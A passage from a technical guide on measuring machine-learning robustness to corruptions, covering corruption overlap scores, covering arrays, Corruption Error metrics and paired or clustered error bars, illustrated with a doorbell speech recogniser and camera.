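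A tester can already get the causes and their frequencies from the list of causes and the field recordings, but identifying distinct effects and combinations takes more work.

### Measuring overlap

Two families *overlap* if training a model on one also makes it robust to the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) give this overlap a score in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. They train one copy of a model on clean images only, a second on clean images and images with corruption 1, and a third on clean images and images with corruption 2, keeping the training otherwise the same. They then test all three on both corruptions.

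Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean images. With $s$ for the model trained on clean images, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the other two, the overlap score is

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{s}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{s}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{s}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose all three models get 90% of clean images right and have these accuracies on blurred ones:

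| Training images | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| clean only | 40% | 40% |
| clean and defocus blur | 80% | 60% |
| clean and motion blur | 64% | 80% |

Training on motion blur adds 40 points on motion blur, while training on defocus blur adds 20, a share of 0.5. On defocus blur, training on motion blur adds 24 of the 40 points gained by training on defocus blur, a share of 0.6. The overlap score is the average of the two shares, 0.55. (Dividing by clean accuracy has no effect here because all three models have the same clean accuracy.) A score of 1 means that either corruption can replace the other, and 0 means that training on one does not help with the other. Both shares are worth keeping because the average can hide a one-sided relationship. For example, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, the same as two shares of 0.5.

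Computing the score requires training many models. For the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, Laugros and colleagues trained thirty models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which took two weeks on one GPU. The two architectures they tried gave very similar scores. A tester who can't retrain the product's model can instead run several available models on every family of perturbations and check, for each pair of families, whether the same models do well on both.

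The scores show that ImageNet-C's noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap a good deal, so its average gives more weight to damage to fine texture than to changes in lighting. Other researchers had made four models more robust, and these improved by 10 to 22 points on the eight corruptions that overlap most, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven.

ImageNet-C also leaves some effects out. None of its 15 corruptions overlapped with covering the edge of a picture or a square inside it, and three of the four "robust" models handled both kinds of covering worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. Dirt on the doorbell's lens is at least loosely similar to the covered square, so a good ImageNet-C score would be weak evidence that a model can handle it.

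### Six groups of image corruptions

In a second paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, the same researchers computed the overlap between each pair of 40 candidate corruptions. They then put corruptions that had similar overlap scores with all the others into six groups: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed remainder.

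As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost on each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for two in different groups, so the grouping also holds for these models. The number six is less certain, because the researchers stopped adding groups when the similarity within them passed 0.5, and a different list of candidates would have given different groups.

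They then drew 1,000 random sets of corruptions for each design in the table and compared the models' losses on each set with their losses on five natural test sets. The natural test sets include new photographs, objects in unusual positions, sketches and artworks.

| Synthetic set | Corruptions | Average correlation with five natural shifts | With ImageNetV2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of 2 groups | 6 | 0.668 | 0.691 |
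| 2 from each of 3 groups | 6 | 0.694 | 0.733 |
| 1 from each of 6 groups | 6 | 0.716 | 0.751 |
| 3 from each of 4 groups | 12 | 0.720 | 0.757 |
| 2 from each of 6 groups | 12 | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| 3 from each of 6 groups | 18 | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 | 0.857 |

Among sets with the same number of corruptions, those that drew on more groups better predicted robustness to natural shifts. An even split between groups mattered at least as much. For 12 corruptions from six groups, the correlation fell from 0.740 with an even split to 0.680 when seven came from one group and one from each of the other five.

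The first paper suggests adding a corruption only if it doesn't overlap with any already in the set. The second paper shows that this rule is too strict, because adding a second and third corruption from each group still helped a little. It is sensible to include one corruption from every group before adding more from any of them.

ImageNetV2 is an exception that the researchers could not explain. ImageNet-C predicted it better than the balanced sets did, although it is less balanced.

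### Why an older study found almost no connection

Taori and colleagues had compared the same two test sets a year earlier with far more models (204) and found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to image corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2. The two studies measured different things, so this result does not contradict the 0.857 in the table.

Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy. Taori and colleagues used *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean score reach:

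$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy on clean images score 64% on new photographs, and those with 80% score 69%. A model that improves from the first pair of scores to the second loses 11 points instead of 12, so it looks more robust. Its effective robustness is still zero, because ordinary models with the same clean accuracy do just as well on new photographs. Better models also tend to lose less accuracy on corrupted images, so losses on corruptions and on new photographs can be highly correlated without any special link between the two kinds of robustness. Laugros and colleagues checked that clean accuracies were comparable, but their models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on extra data, so I think this effect explains much of the gap between 0.857 and 0.24.

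Taori and colleagues found no single synthetic test that consistently predicted all the natural shifts. Some tests, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly than others with shifts between datasets, but training on these perturbations gave models no substantial effective robustness to those shifts.

Both studies are old, and most of their models learned from ImageNet alone. Later evidence is mixed. Agnihotri and colleagues found that an average over many corruptions was a better guide to performance in ACDC's real bad weather than synthetic fog or brightness alone. This is consistent with using broad sets, but they did not vary the number of groups. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pretrained models did well on controlled shifts but often less well on real-world datasets. A broad, balanced set is therefore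 the best available choice for screening, but it does not replace recordings from the porch.

### Covering pairs with 16 settings

Disturbances also occur together. The list for the doorbell's speech recogniser has five: traffic noise, water in the microphone, clipping, noise suppression and lost packets. With four levels each, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations.

A *covering array* is a much smaller set in which every pair of levels from two different factors occurs at least once. Five factors form ten pairs of factors, each with 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 combinations to cover. One setting covers ten of them, so no array can have fewer than 16 settings, and 16 are enough. Half of such an array looks like this, with invented levels:

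| | Traffic SNR | Loss from water | Samples clipped | Noise suppression | Packets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 dB | 0 dB | 0% | 0 dB | 0% |
| 2 | 15 dB | 5 dB | 1% | 12 dB | 10% |
| 3 | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5% | 18 dB | 1% |
| 4 | 15 dB | 20 dB | 10% | 6 dB | 5% |
| 5 | 10 dB | 0 dB | 1% | 6 dB | 1% |
| 6 | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0% | 18 dB | 5% |
| 7 | 10 dB | 10 dB | 10% | 12 dB | 0% |
| 8 | 10 dB | 20 dB | 5% | 0 dB | 10% |

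Rows 1 to 4 combine light traffic noise once with each level of every other factor. Rows 5 to 8 do the same for 10 dB, and the eight missing rows do so for 5 dB and 1 dB.

Rows 4 and 8 can't happen. Water that takes away 20 dB leaves a tenth of the amplitude, so a visitor would have to be ten times as loud as someone who just overloads a dry microphone. Deleting row 4 would be a mistake, because it is the only row that contains its nine other pairs. The tester can split it in two instead:

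- 15 dB of SNR, 20 dB of water loss, **no clipping**, 6 dB of suppression, 5% of packets lost
- 15 dB of SNR, **no water loss**, 10% clipped, 6 dB of suppression, 5% of packets lost

Together these cover all nine. One of the rows not shown also combines 20 dB of water loss with clipping, so three splits give 19 settings. Software can do this automatically for larger problems. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), generators often treat the task as constraint solving, and the tester only has to supply the forbidden pairs.

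#### The order of the effects

The table's columns follow the signal's path from the street to the model, and the tester should apply the effects in that order. Suppose a voice peaks at 1.5, the converter's limit is 1 and water halves the amplitude. In the right order, the water lowers the peak to 0.75 before it reaches the converter, so the peak keeps its shape. If the tester applies clipping first, the peak is cut to 1 and then halved to 0.5, which leaves a flattened top that the real device would not produce.

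Applying perturbations in their physical order also keeps the number of tests down. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, count 216 settings for three perturbations with six levels each (including "none"). Counting every possible order as a separate test would give 916.

### What pairs leave out

The 16 settings include only 160 of the 640 three-way combinations of levels, so testing them will probably miss a failure that occurs only when traffic noise, strong suppression and lost packets coincide.

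The usual argument for testing only combinations of a few factors comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90% of failures. It still recommends adding random tests, because a fault may appear only when more factors combine than those tests cover. That figure may not carry over to neural networks, whose failures usually don't come from one faulty branch in the code.

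In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what small sets of perturbations miss for models that answer questions about pictures. They took 1,500 questions and altered the pictures in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 tests per question that altered either the picture or the question, and 400 joint tests that altered both. They ran all the tests on four models. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-VL passed the unaltered test and all 40 single-alteration tests, it failed at least one joint test on about 29%. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 26%.

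These percentages overstate how often a user would see a failure. Each question had 400 chances to fail, and fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests on those questions failed. But the failures weren't just random variation, since about 90% of them recurred when the researchers reran the tests.

Wan and Wang had the results of all 400 joint tests, so they could compare ways of choosing 25 of them. The table gives the share of the vulnerable questions that each method found.

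| Choice of 25 joint tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 43% | 44% |
| pairwise array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| strongest settings first | 65% | 68% |
| settings that most often broke three other models | 80% | 80% |

Even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer failures than the strongest settings did, since covering pairs is a different goal from finding failures. But of the questions that passed all single tests and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% still failed at some milder combination. This is partly because a milder setting puts its typing errors in other places, so the strong version does not include all of the milder version's errors.

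Learning from other models worked best, but it requires running the full grid on those models first. The approach makes sense for a team that tests successive versions of a product.

### Predicting larger combinations

Arif and colleagues tried to avoid testing larger combinations. If two disturbances act independently, the chance of a correct answer under both is the product of the chances under each. In their example, accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and a third disturbance with an accuracy of 0.7 lowers it to 0.504.

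The rule needs a correction if the model makes errors on clean data. If its clean accuracy is also 0.9, the first disturbance has not lowered accuracy, and the predicted accuracy for the pair should be 0.8 instead of 0.72. The correction is to divide each accuracy by the clean accuracy before multiplying them, then multiply the result by the clean accuracy.

Real disturbances often interact, so TestifAI tests every setting of each disturbance alone and in pairs, then trains a small model on the results to predict the other combinations. Across five tasks, its estimates for groups of settings were usually close, but the error reached 11 points for settings in which all three disturbances were strong. Testers worry most about these cases, so a few of them are worth testing directly.

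### Grids, random draws and searches

| Method | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| full grid | showing where performance starts to fall | multiplies with every added factor |
| pairwise array | a broad first check of combinations | most three-way combinations stay untested |
| random draws from field data | estimating how often the system fails in use | seldom reaches rare settings |
| search for the worst setting | finding the most harmful realistic disturbance | says nothing about how often it occurs |

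Random sampling needs many draws to find rare failures. If one setting in 100 causes a failure, 100 random draws have a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of missing every such setting.

A search uses earlier results to decide which perturbations to test next. If it looks only for the largest drop in accuracy, it tends to end at pictures that nobody could recognise. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for settings that greatly reduce accuracy while the input still resembles the original. On 1,296 combinations of four perturbations, it found far more of these settings than a search for accuracy loss alone.

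TESTNAV reduced the number of tests only modestly. It needed 36% to 89% of all combinations to find every one of the best trade-offs, and simpler searches did better in five of eight comparisons. A setting that keeps the data similar to the original may also still not occur in the field. If the full grid is only a few hundred quick tests, I see little reason not to run all of it.

#### The worst noise within a limit

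A search is more useful when the family has a continuous range and the tester can state a physical limit. Haidamous and Hoog Antink (2026), in *Task- and Metric-Specific Signal Quality Indices for Medical Time Series*, search for the most harmful noise in ECG and optical pulse recordings. Their purpose is to flag recordings on which an algorithm is unreliable, but the same method can test a model:

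$$q(x) = \min_{a,\,b}\ h\big(M(x + n_{a,b}),\ M(x)\big)$$

$M$ is the model, $x$ the recording and $n_{a,b}$ random noise limited to frequencies between $a$ and $b$. The score $h$ measures how well the model's outputs with and without the noise agree, so the method needs no correct labels. The SNR must be at least 25 dB over the whole recording and at least 10 dB at every sample. The per-sample limit prevents the noise from being concentrated on one heartbeat and wiping it out.

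The search changes only the two cut-off frequencies. It tries five frequency bands at a time for at most two rounds and keeps the band that changes the output most. An adversarial attack on a ten-second ECG sampled at 500 Hz could change 5,000 values separately. By changing only two parameters, the search can produce far fewer disturbances that could not come from a body or cable.

For a model that detects atrial fibrillation from an ECG, accuracy was 98.1% on recordings where no tested band changed the model's answer and 61.2% where at least one did, a gap of 37 points. The better of two quality measures that the researchers had trained on labelled data produced a gap of 9 points. How clean a signal looks is a poor guide to whether a particular program can read it. In another test, the method gave its lowest score to an ECG whose heartbeats a person could easily find. The low score was justified,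 because the detector had mistaken other waves for beats.

A 10 dB limit on each sample lets it change by at most about a third of its own value, so the flat stretches between heartbeats stay almost free of noise. Real muscle noise fills those stretches too, and relaxing the limit improved results on both ECG tasks. The best overall SNR ranged from 10 dB for finding heartbeats to 35 dB for the pulse recordings. The search makes about ten attempts per recording, so it may miss the worst case.

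A tester could report the share of recordings on which at least one band within the limits changes a correct answer, and the band that does so most often. If that band is around 20 Hz, for example, muscle noise is worth testing more. The share is not a failure rate, because real noise isn't chosen to fall in the worst band for each recording.

### Families that developers don't see

Any fixed set loses value once developers tune their models to it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built ten new corruptions that differ as much as possible from those in ImageNet-C but are equally hard for an ordinary model. They then tested several training methods that alter the training images to make models more robust. These are the error rates:

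| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian looked equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian kept almost none. The new set wasn't simply harder, because robust models that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent drop.

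Leaving the test corruptions out of the training data doesn't prevent this. One common training method overlays shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks much like motion blur. Models trained that way did better on motion blur even though their training data contained none. A held-back family therefore has to differ from the training corruptions in effect, not just in name, with an overlap score near zero. SensorFault-Bench separates training faults from scored ones, but some faults in the two sets are closely related.

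Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruptions into one set for development and another for the final test. For a product, though, it would be irresponsible to hide a known hazard from the people who could fix it. The doorbell's developers should know that rain wets the lens and lorries drown out speech, and should train for both. The tester can keep back particular recordings, such as traffic from other streets, plus one or two whole families of corruption that are plausible but not on the developers' list, such as a spider's web across the lens. Li and colleagues found that web-scale training data already contains many public corruptions, so new recordings are safer than a published collection.

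A family of perturbations held back from the developers can test for unforeseen variation only until the developers learn of it. If a doorbell camera's model fails on images with a spider's web over the lens, the tester has to tell the developers. Spider's webs then belong on the ordinary list of perturbations, and the tester needs a new family to hold back.

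## Scoring the tests and judging the result

A test with 15 corruptions at five severities gives 75 error rates per model, plus one for clean data. Different ways of combining these rates can rank the same models differently, so the tester should choose a score that suits the decision.

### Corruption Error

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every model with AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying images. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, the *Corruption Error* is

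$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

A model's Corruption Error for one type of corruption is the sum of its errors across five severity levels, divided by the same sum for a baseline model. For example, if a model's errors in fog are 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80%, they sum to 265. If the baseline's errors are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, they sum to 395, and the Corruption Error is 265/395, or 67%. The *mean Corruption Error* (mCE) is the average of the Corruption Errors for all corruption types.

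The relative form first subtracts each model's clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^5 \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

With clean errors of 20% for the model and 43.5% for the baseline (AlexNet's actual figure), this is (10 + 20 + 30 + 45 + 60)/(16.5 + 26.5 + 36.5 + 46.5 + 51.5) = 165/177.5, or 93%. The original paper omits the formula's inner brackets, so a literal reading subtracts the clean error only once and gives 70%. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets.

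The two results disagree because the model was already much better on clean images. Its average error in fog is 26 points below the baseline's, but 23.5 points of that gap already exist on clean images. Fog adds 33 points to the model's error and 35.5 to the baseline's. The results also disagree for real models. The mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but the relative mCE did not improve.

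Someone choosing a model should go by the errors it will make, as with accented speech and sensor faults, so the plain form is more relevant to them. The relative form helps researchers tell whether a new method adds robustness beyond what better clean accuracy brings.

The choice of baseline can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has errors of 40% in fog and 20% in bright light, and model B has 50% and 14%. A has the lower average error, 30% against 32%. Dividing each error by that of a baseline with errors of 80% and 40% gives averages of 50% for A and 49% for B, so B now ranks higher. The order changes because the division gives more weight to corruptions on which the baseline has low error. Saxena and colleagues use Gemma-3-12B as the baseline on one of their two question sets and Molmo2-8B on the other, so their mCE values can't be compared with those from ImageNet-C.

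Even the names are unreliable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses "mCE" for a plain average without a baseline. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which tests models on pathology images, divides the average error by the model's own clean error and calls the result relative Corruption Error. The model in the fog example would get all of these scores:

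| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption Error, Hendrycks and Dietterich | 265 / 395 | 67% |
| relative Corruption Error, Hendrycks and Dietterich | 165 / 177.5 | 93% |
| "mCE", *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* | 265 / 5 | 53% |
| "relative mCE", same paper | 53 − 20 | 33 points |
| "relative Corruption Error", *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* | 53 / 20 | 2.65 |

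Saxena and colleagues use the name for another quantity, the drop in accuracy as a share of what the model gains from seeing the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, meaning that its accuracy rose when the pictures were corrupted. But seeing the picture added only 7.1 points to this model's accuracy, so the rise was about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions.

### Word error rate and predicted speech quality

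For speech, *Speech Robust Bench* divides the rise in word error rate from clean to perturbed recordings by an estimate of how much worse the perturbed ones sound, so errors count for more when the recordings still sound good. The estimate comes from DNSMOS and PESQ, two programs that predict listeners' ratings. The benchmark reverses these ratings, so that higher means worse, and rescales them to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. A rise of 6 points becomes 6/0.50 = 12 with a quality loss of 50, and 6/0.75 = 8 with a loss of 75.

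Predicted sound quality is a questionable measure of difficulty. For synthetic speech, DNSMOS gives a loss of 15.7 and PESQ a loss of 83.4, probably because a synthetic voice sounds clean but differs from the original recording that PESQ compares it with. A 6-point rise would become 38 using DNSMOS and 7 using PESQ. The benchmark averages the two estimates. For accented speech, it uses only DNSMOS, and the clips were also chosen for their high DNSMOS ratings, which makes the divisor small and the accent scores large.

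Canary's 205-point rise on accented Spanish, probably caused by repetition loops, became a normalised score of 699.9. Its average over seven kinds of test was 120.3, but 23.7 without the accent test. The median of the seven is 28.6. A tester who publishes an average of such scores should print the individual scores next to it.

### Average, worst case and expected use

| Score | Decision it serves | What it can hide |
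|---|---|---|
| average with equal weights | which models to shortlist | a single disastrous setting |
| worst setting | what to fix, or where to forbid use | how rarely that setting occurs |
| average weighted by frequency | how many failures to expect in use | rare failures with serious consequences |

The first two scores can conflict, as they did for two of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested on MMBench. Molmo2-8B had the largest worst-case drop of the nine main models, at 33.9 points, compared with 30.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. But Molmo2-8B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in only 6 of the 133 settings, compared with 13 for InternVL3.5-4B, and it had the better mCE (78.2% against 98.3%). Both models had their worst drop when pictures were enlarged sixfold. If the product never enlarges its pictures that much, the worst-case scores are irrelevant and Molmo2-8B is the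 better choice.

Saxena and colleagues recommend ranking models by mCE and assessing deployment risk by the worst drop and the number of severe drops. Both risk scores count every setting equally, however unlikely it is, so an operator with field recordings should also calculate the frequency-weighted average, including clean conditions.

### How much of a drop is chance

A score on a sample of questions has a standard error, which for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions is

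$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 88% accuracy on 869 questions, roughly as on MMBench, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 2.2 points either way. Many of the drops in accuracy in such a benchmark are smaller than that.

But both scores come from the same questions, and most answers don't change. Comparing the answers question by question removes the part of the uncertainty that the two scores share. Here is an invented result:

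| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 735 | 30 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 13 | 91 |

Accuracy falls from 765 to 748 correct answers, a drop of 17/869, or 2.0 points. Only the 43 answers that changed between right and wrong matter for its uncertainty. With $b$ answers that became wrong and $c$ that became right,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{43 - 0.33}}{869} = 0.75 \text{ points}$$

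The 95% interval for the drop is 0.5 to 3.4 points, so the perturbation probably lowered the model's score. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from −1.2 to 5.1, which includes zero. Testers should save the model's answer to every test item, because the narrower interval can't be calculated from two published percentages.

#### Related items

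The formulas assume independent items, but twenty messages from one visitor share a voice, and neighbouring video frames are nearly the same picture. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered* standard errors, which take such groups of related items into account. For large samples, the calculation comes to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}} D^2}$$

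To get $D$ for a cluster, the tester subtracts the overall average score from each item's score and adds up the differences. When the items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the differences don't cancel out, and the standard error grows. If 30 people each record 20 messages and results from the same person have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error at 90% accuracy then rises from 1.2 to 2.1 points. One picture tested at five severities is also a cluster, so it doesn't count as five independent tests.

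The score also depends partly on which noise happens to be used. Saxena and colleagues used one random draw per picture and setting, and another draw could give a slightly different score. For the doorbell, the tester should mix the messages with several traffic recordings.

#### The worst of 133

The largest of many noisy measurements is usually too large. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), if $N$ options are equally good, the apparent winner is overestimated on average by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values. That maximum is about 2.6 for 133 settings. If all 133 were equally harmful and each measured drop had a standard error of 0.75 points, the largest measured drop would be about 2 points too high on average.

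The bias from picking the worst setting is smaller when one setting clearly stands out, as sixfold enlargement does on MMBench. It could be large on MMMU-Pro. If a harmless perturbation changed 15% of the 532 answers between right and wrong at random, each drop would have a standard error of 1.7 points, and the worst of 133 such settings would show a drop of about 4.4 points. The worst drop for both Molmo2 models was 5.6 points. A tester can avoid this bias by finding the worst setting on half of the questions and measuring the drop on the other half.

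### When corruption seems to help

In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models on Bench-C, which has 849 multiple-choice questions and 19 corruptions at five severities. They picked the questions from a pool of about 4,000, favouring those where corruption changed the answers of three small models. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the losses don't represent those on ordinary questions.

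At the mildest severity, accuracy rose in 28 of the 247 combinations of model and corruption. The largest gain was 1.3 points, for Falcon2 under a brightness change that turned 40 wrong answers right and 29 right answers wrong. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{69 - 0.14}/849$, or 1.0 point, so even this gain could easily be due to chance.

The net gain also hides the 69 answers that changed between right and wrong. To detect changes that accuracy misses, Sui and colleagues examine the probability that the model gives to each option. Their *calibration error* is the distance between the model's confidence in its answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. A model whose confidence in a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 keeps its accuracy, but its calibration error rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With $\Delta C$ for the change in calibration error and $\Delta S$ for the change in uncertainty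 (how evenly the probability is spread over the options), their Robustness Alignment Score is

$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and otherwise 0. The two products penalise a model that becomes surer while its calibration gets worse, or less sure while its calibration improves.

All 28 accuracy gains had a negative score, which shows that mild corruption disturbed the models' probabilities. Sui and colleagues' conclusion that the predictions got worse despite the higher accuracy is too strong, because the average calibration error fell in 8 of the 28 cases. Because the penalties can only lower the score, even small random shifts in both directions produce a negative average. The disturbance matters for a doorbell that reports a person only when its confidence exceeds 0.7, because the owner would miss an alert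 if confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.6. The tester should apply the product's own threshold before counting errors.

The new score adds little for ranking models, because its ranking is nearly the same as the ranking by loss of accuracy (rank correlation 0.96). Qwen2.5-VL came last on both measures but still answered the most questions correctly on corrupted pictures (55%), because it started with the highest accuracy on clean pictures.

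### Results that mislead

Robustness gains are hard to interpret when a model has been trained on the perturbations used to test it. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025), a simulated car completed 57% of its drives in fog after its model was retrained with perturbed images, up from 14%. The study's perturbations include a fog filter, so fog was probably not new to the model. The retraining also used new roads, and success in clear weather rose from 64% to 78%. Comparison with a second model retrained on the same roads without perturbations would have shown how much of the gain came from the roads.

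Preprocessing can remove or weaken a perturbation before it reaches the model. A filter can remove mains hum from an ECG, and shrinking a picture can reduce its noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 20 to 5. The tester should therefore compare the input that reaches the model with and without the perturbation.

Scores that divide by the clean error are especially sensitive to wrong labels. For example, a detector that answers "person" or "no person" might be wrong on 2% of clean pictures and 10% of rainy ones. If 4% of the labels are wrong, independently of the detector's mistakes, the measured error rates are 5.8% and 13.2%. The rise is still close to the true 8 points, but the ratio falls from 5 to 2.3.

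**A component's score can hide system failure.** Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the same perturbations to two networks, one that labels every pixel of a street image and one that steers a car in two simulators. Each driving figure in the table covers 50 drives, on ten roads at five perturbation strengths. The labelling score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Perturbation | Labelling score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
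|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Changing the contrast didn't affect the labelling score, but it made the car fail almost half of its drives in one simulator. Impulse noise hurt the labelling score but not the driving. The table shows that robustness in one task is a poor guide to robustness in another, even for the same perturbation. It doesn't show how labelling errors affect driving, because the labelling network isn't part of the driving system.

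When a car is driving, a small steering error changes the next picture, so errors can build up or cancel out in ways that a test on single pictures can't reveal. Counting completed drives captures some of this, but it doesn't measure how steadily the car drives. With Gaussian noise in the Udacity simulator, the car completed 86% of its drives, but its sideways jitter on those drives rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

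For the doorbell, word error rate is a component score. If each word has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 60% of ten-word messages have no errors ($0.95^{10}$). Some of the other 40% are still clear, but a single missing "not" can reverse a message's meaning. A better system score is the share of messages from which the owner can tell what the visitor wanted.

### A pass rule fixed in advance

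If the team chooses the limits after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a rule that the system passes. For the doorbell's speech recogniser, it could write down this rule before the test:

1. A message counts as understood if a person who reads only the transcript can say what the visitor wanted.
2. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, the lower bound for the share understood must be at least 90%.
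3. In every condition within the expected range, the lower bound must be at least 75%.
4. Results beyond the expected range go into the report but don't affect the decision.

The lower bound is the measured share minus 1.645 standard errors, which gives 95% confidence that the true share is at or above that bound. The team could add the same minimum for each group of speakers.

In this invented example, 400 people each recorded one message per condition. A separate group listened to the recordings to show how well a better recogniser could do.

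| Condition | Share of use | Understood by listeners | Understood from transcript | Lower bound | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, SNR above 10 dB | 76% | 99% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 75% | pass |
| dry, 5 to 10 dB | 14% | 98% | 93.0% | 90.9% | 75% | pass |
| dry, below 5 dB | 5% | 91% | 77.0% | 73.5% | 75% | **fail** |
| wet microphone | 5% | 96% | 88.0% | 85.3% | 75% | pass |
| weighted by use | 100% | 98% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 90% | pass |
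| −3 dB, beyond the range | – | 58% | 41.0% | 37.0% | none | report only |

The same people spoke in every condition, so the results may be correlated across conditions. The weighted row therefore uses the largest possible standard error, which is the weighted sum of the four separate standard errors.

The recogniser fails because it got 308 of the 400 messages in loud traffic right and needed 314, even though its score of 77% is above the required 75%. Listeners understood 91% of the 400 messages, so the recordings contain most of the information the recogniser missed, and the team can look for the fault in the noise suppression or the recogniser.

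After a repair, the team should test with new recordings, because it may have tuned the system to the old ones. The rule should also limit the number of attempts. A system whose true success rate on messages in loud traffic is 75% has about a 6% chance of passing that row in one test, but a 46% chance of passing it at least once in ten tests.
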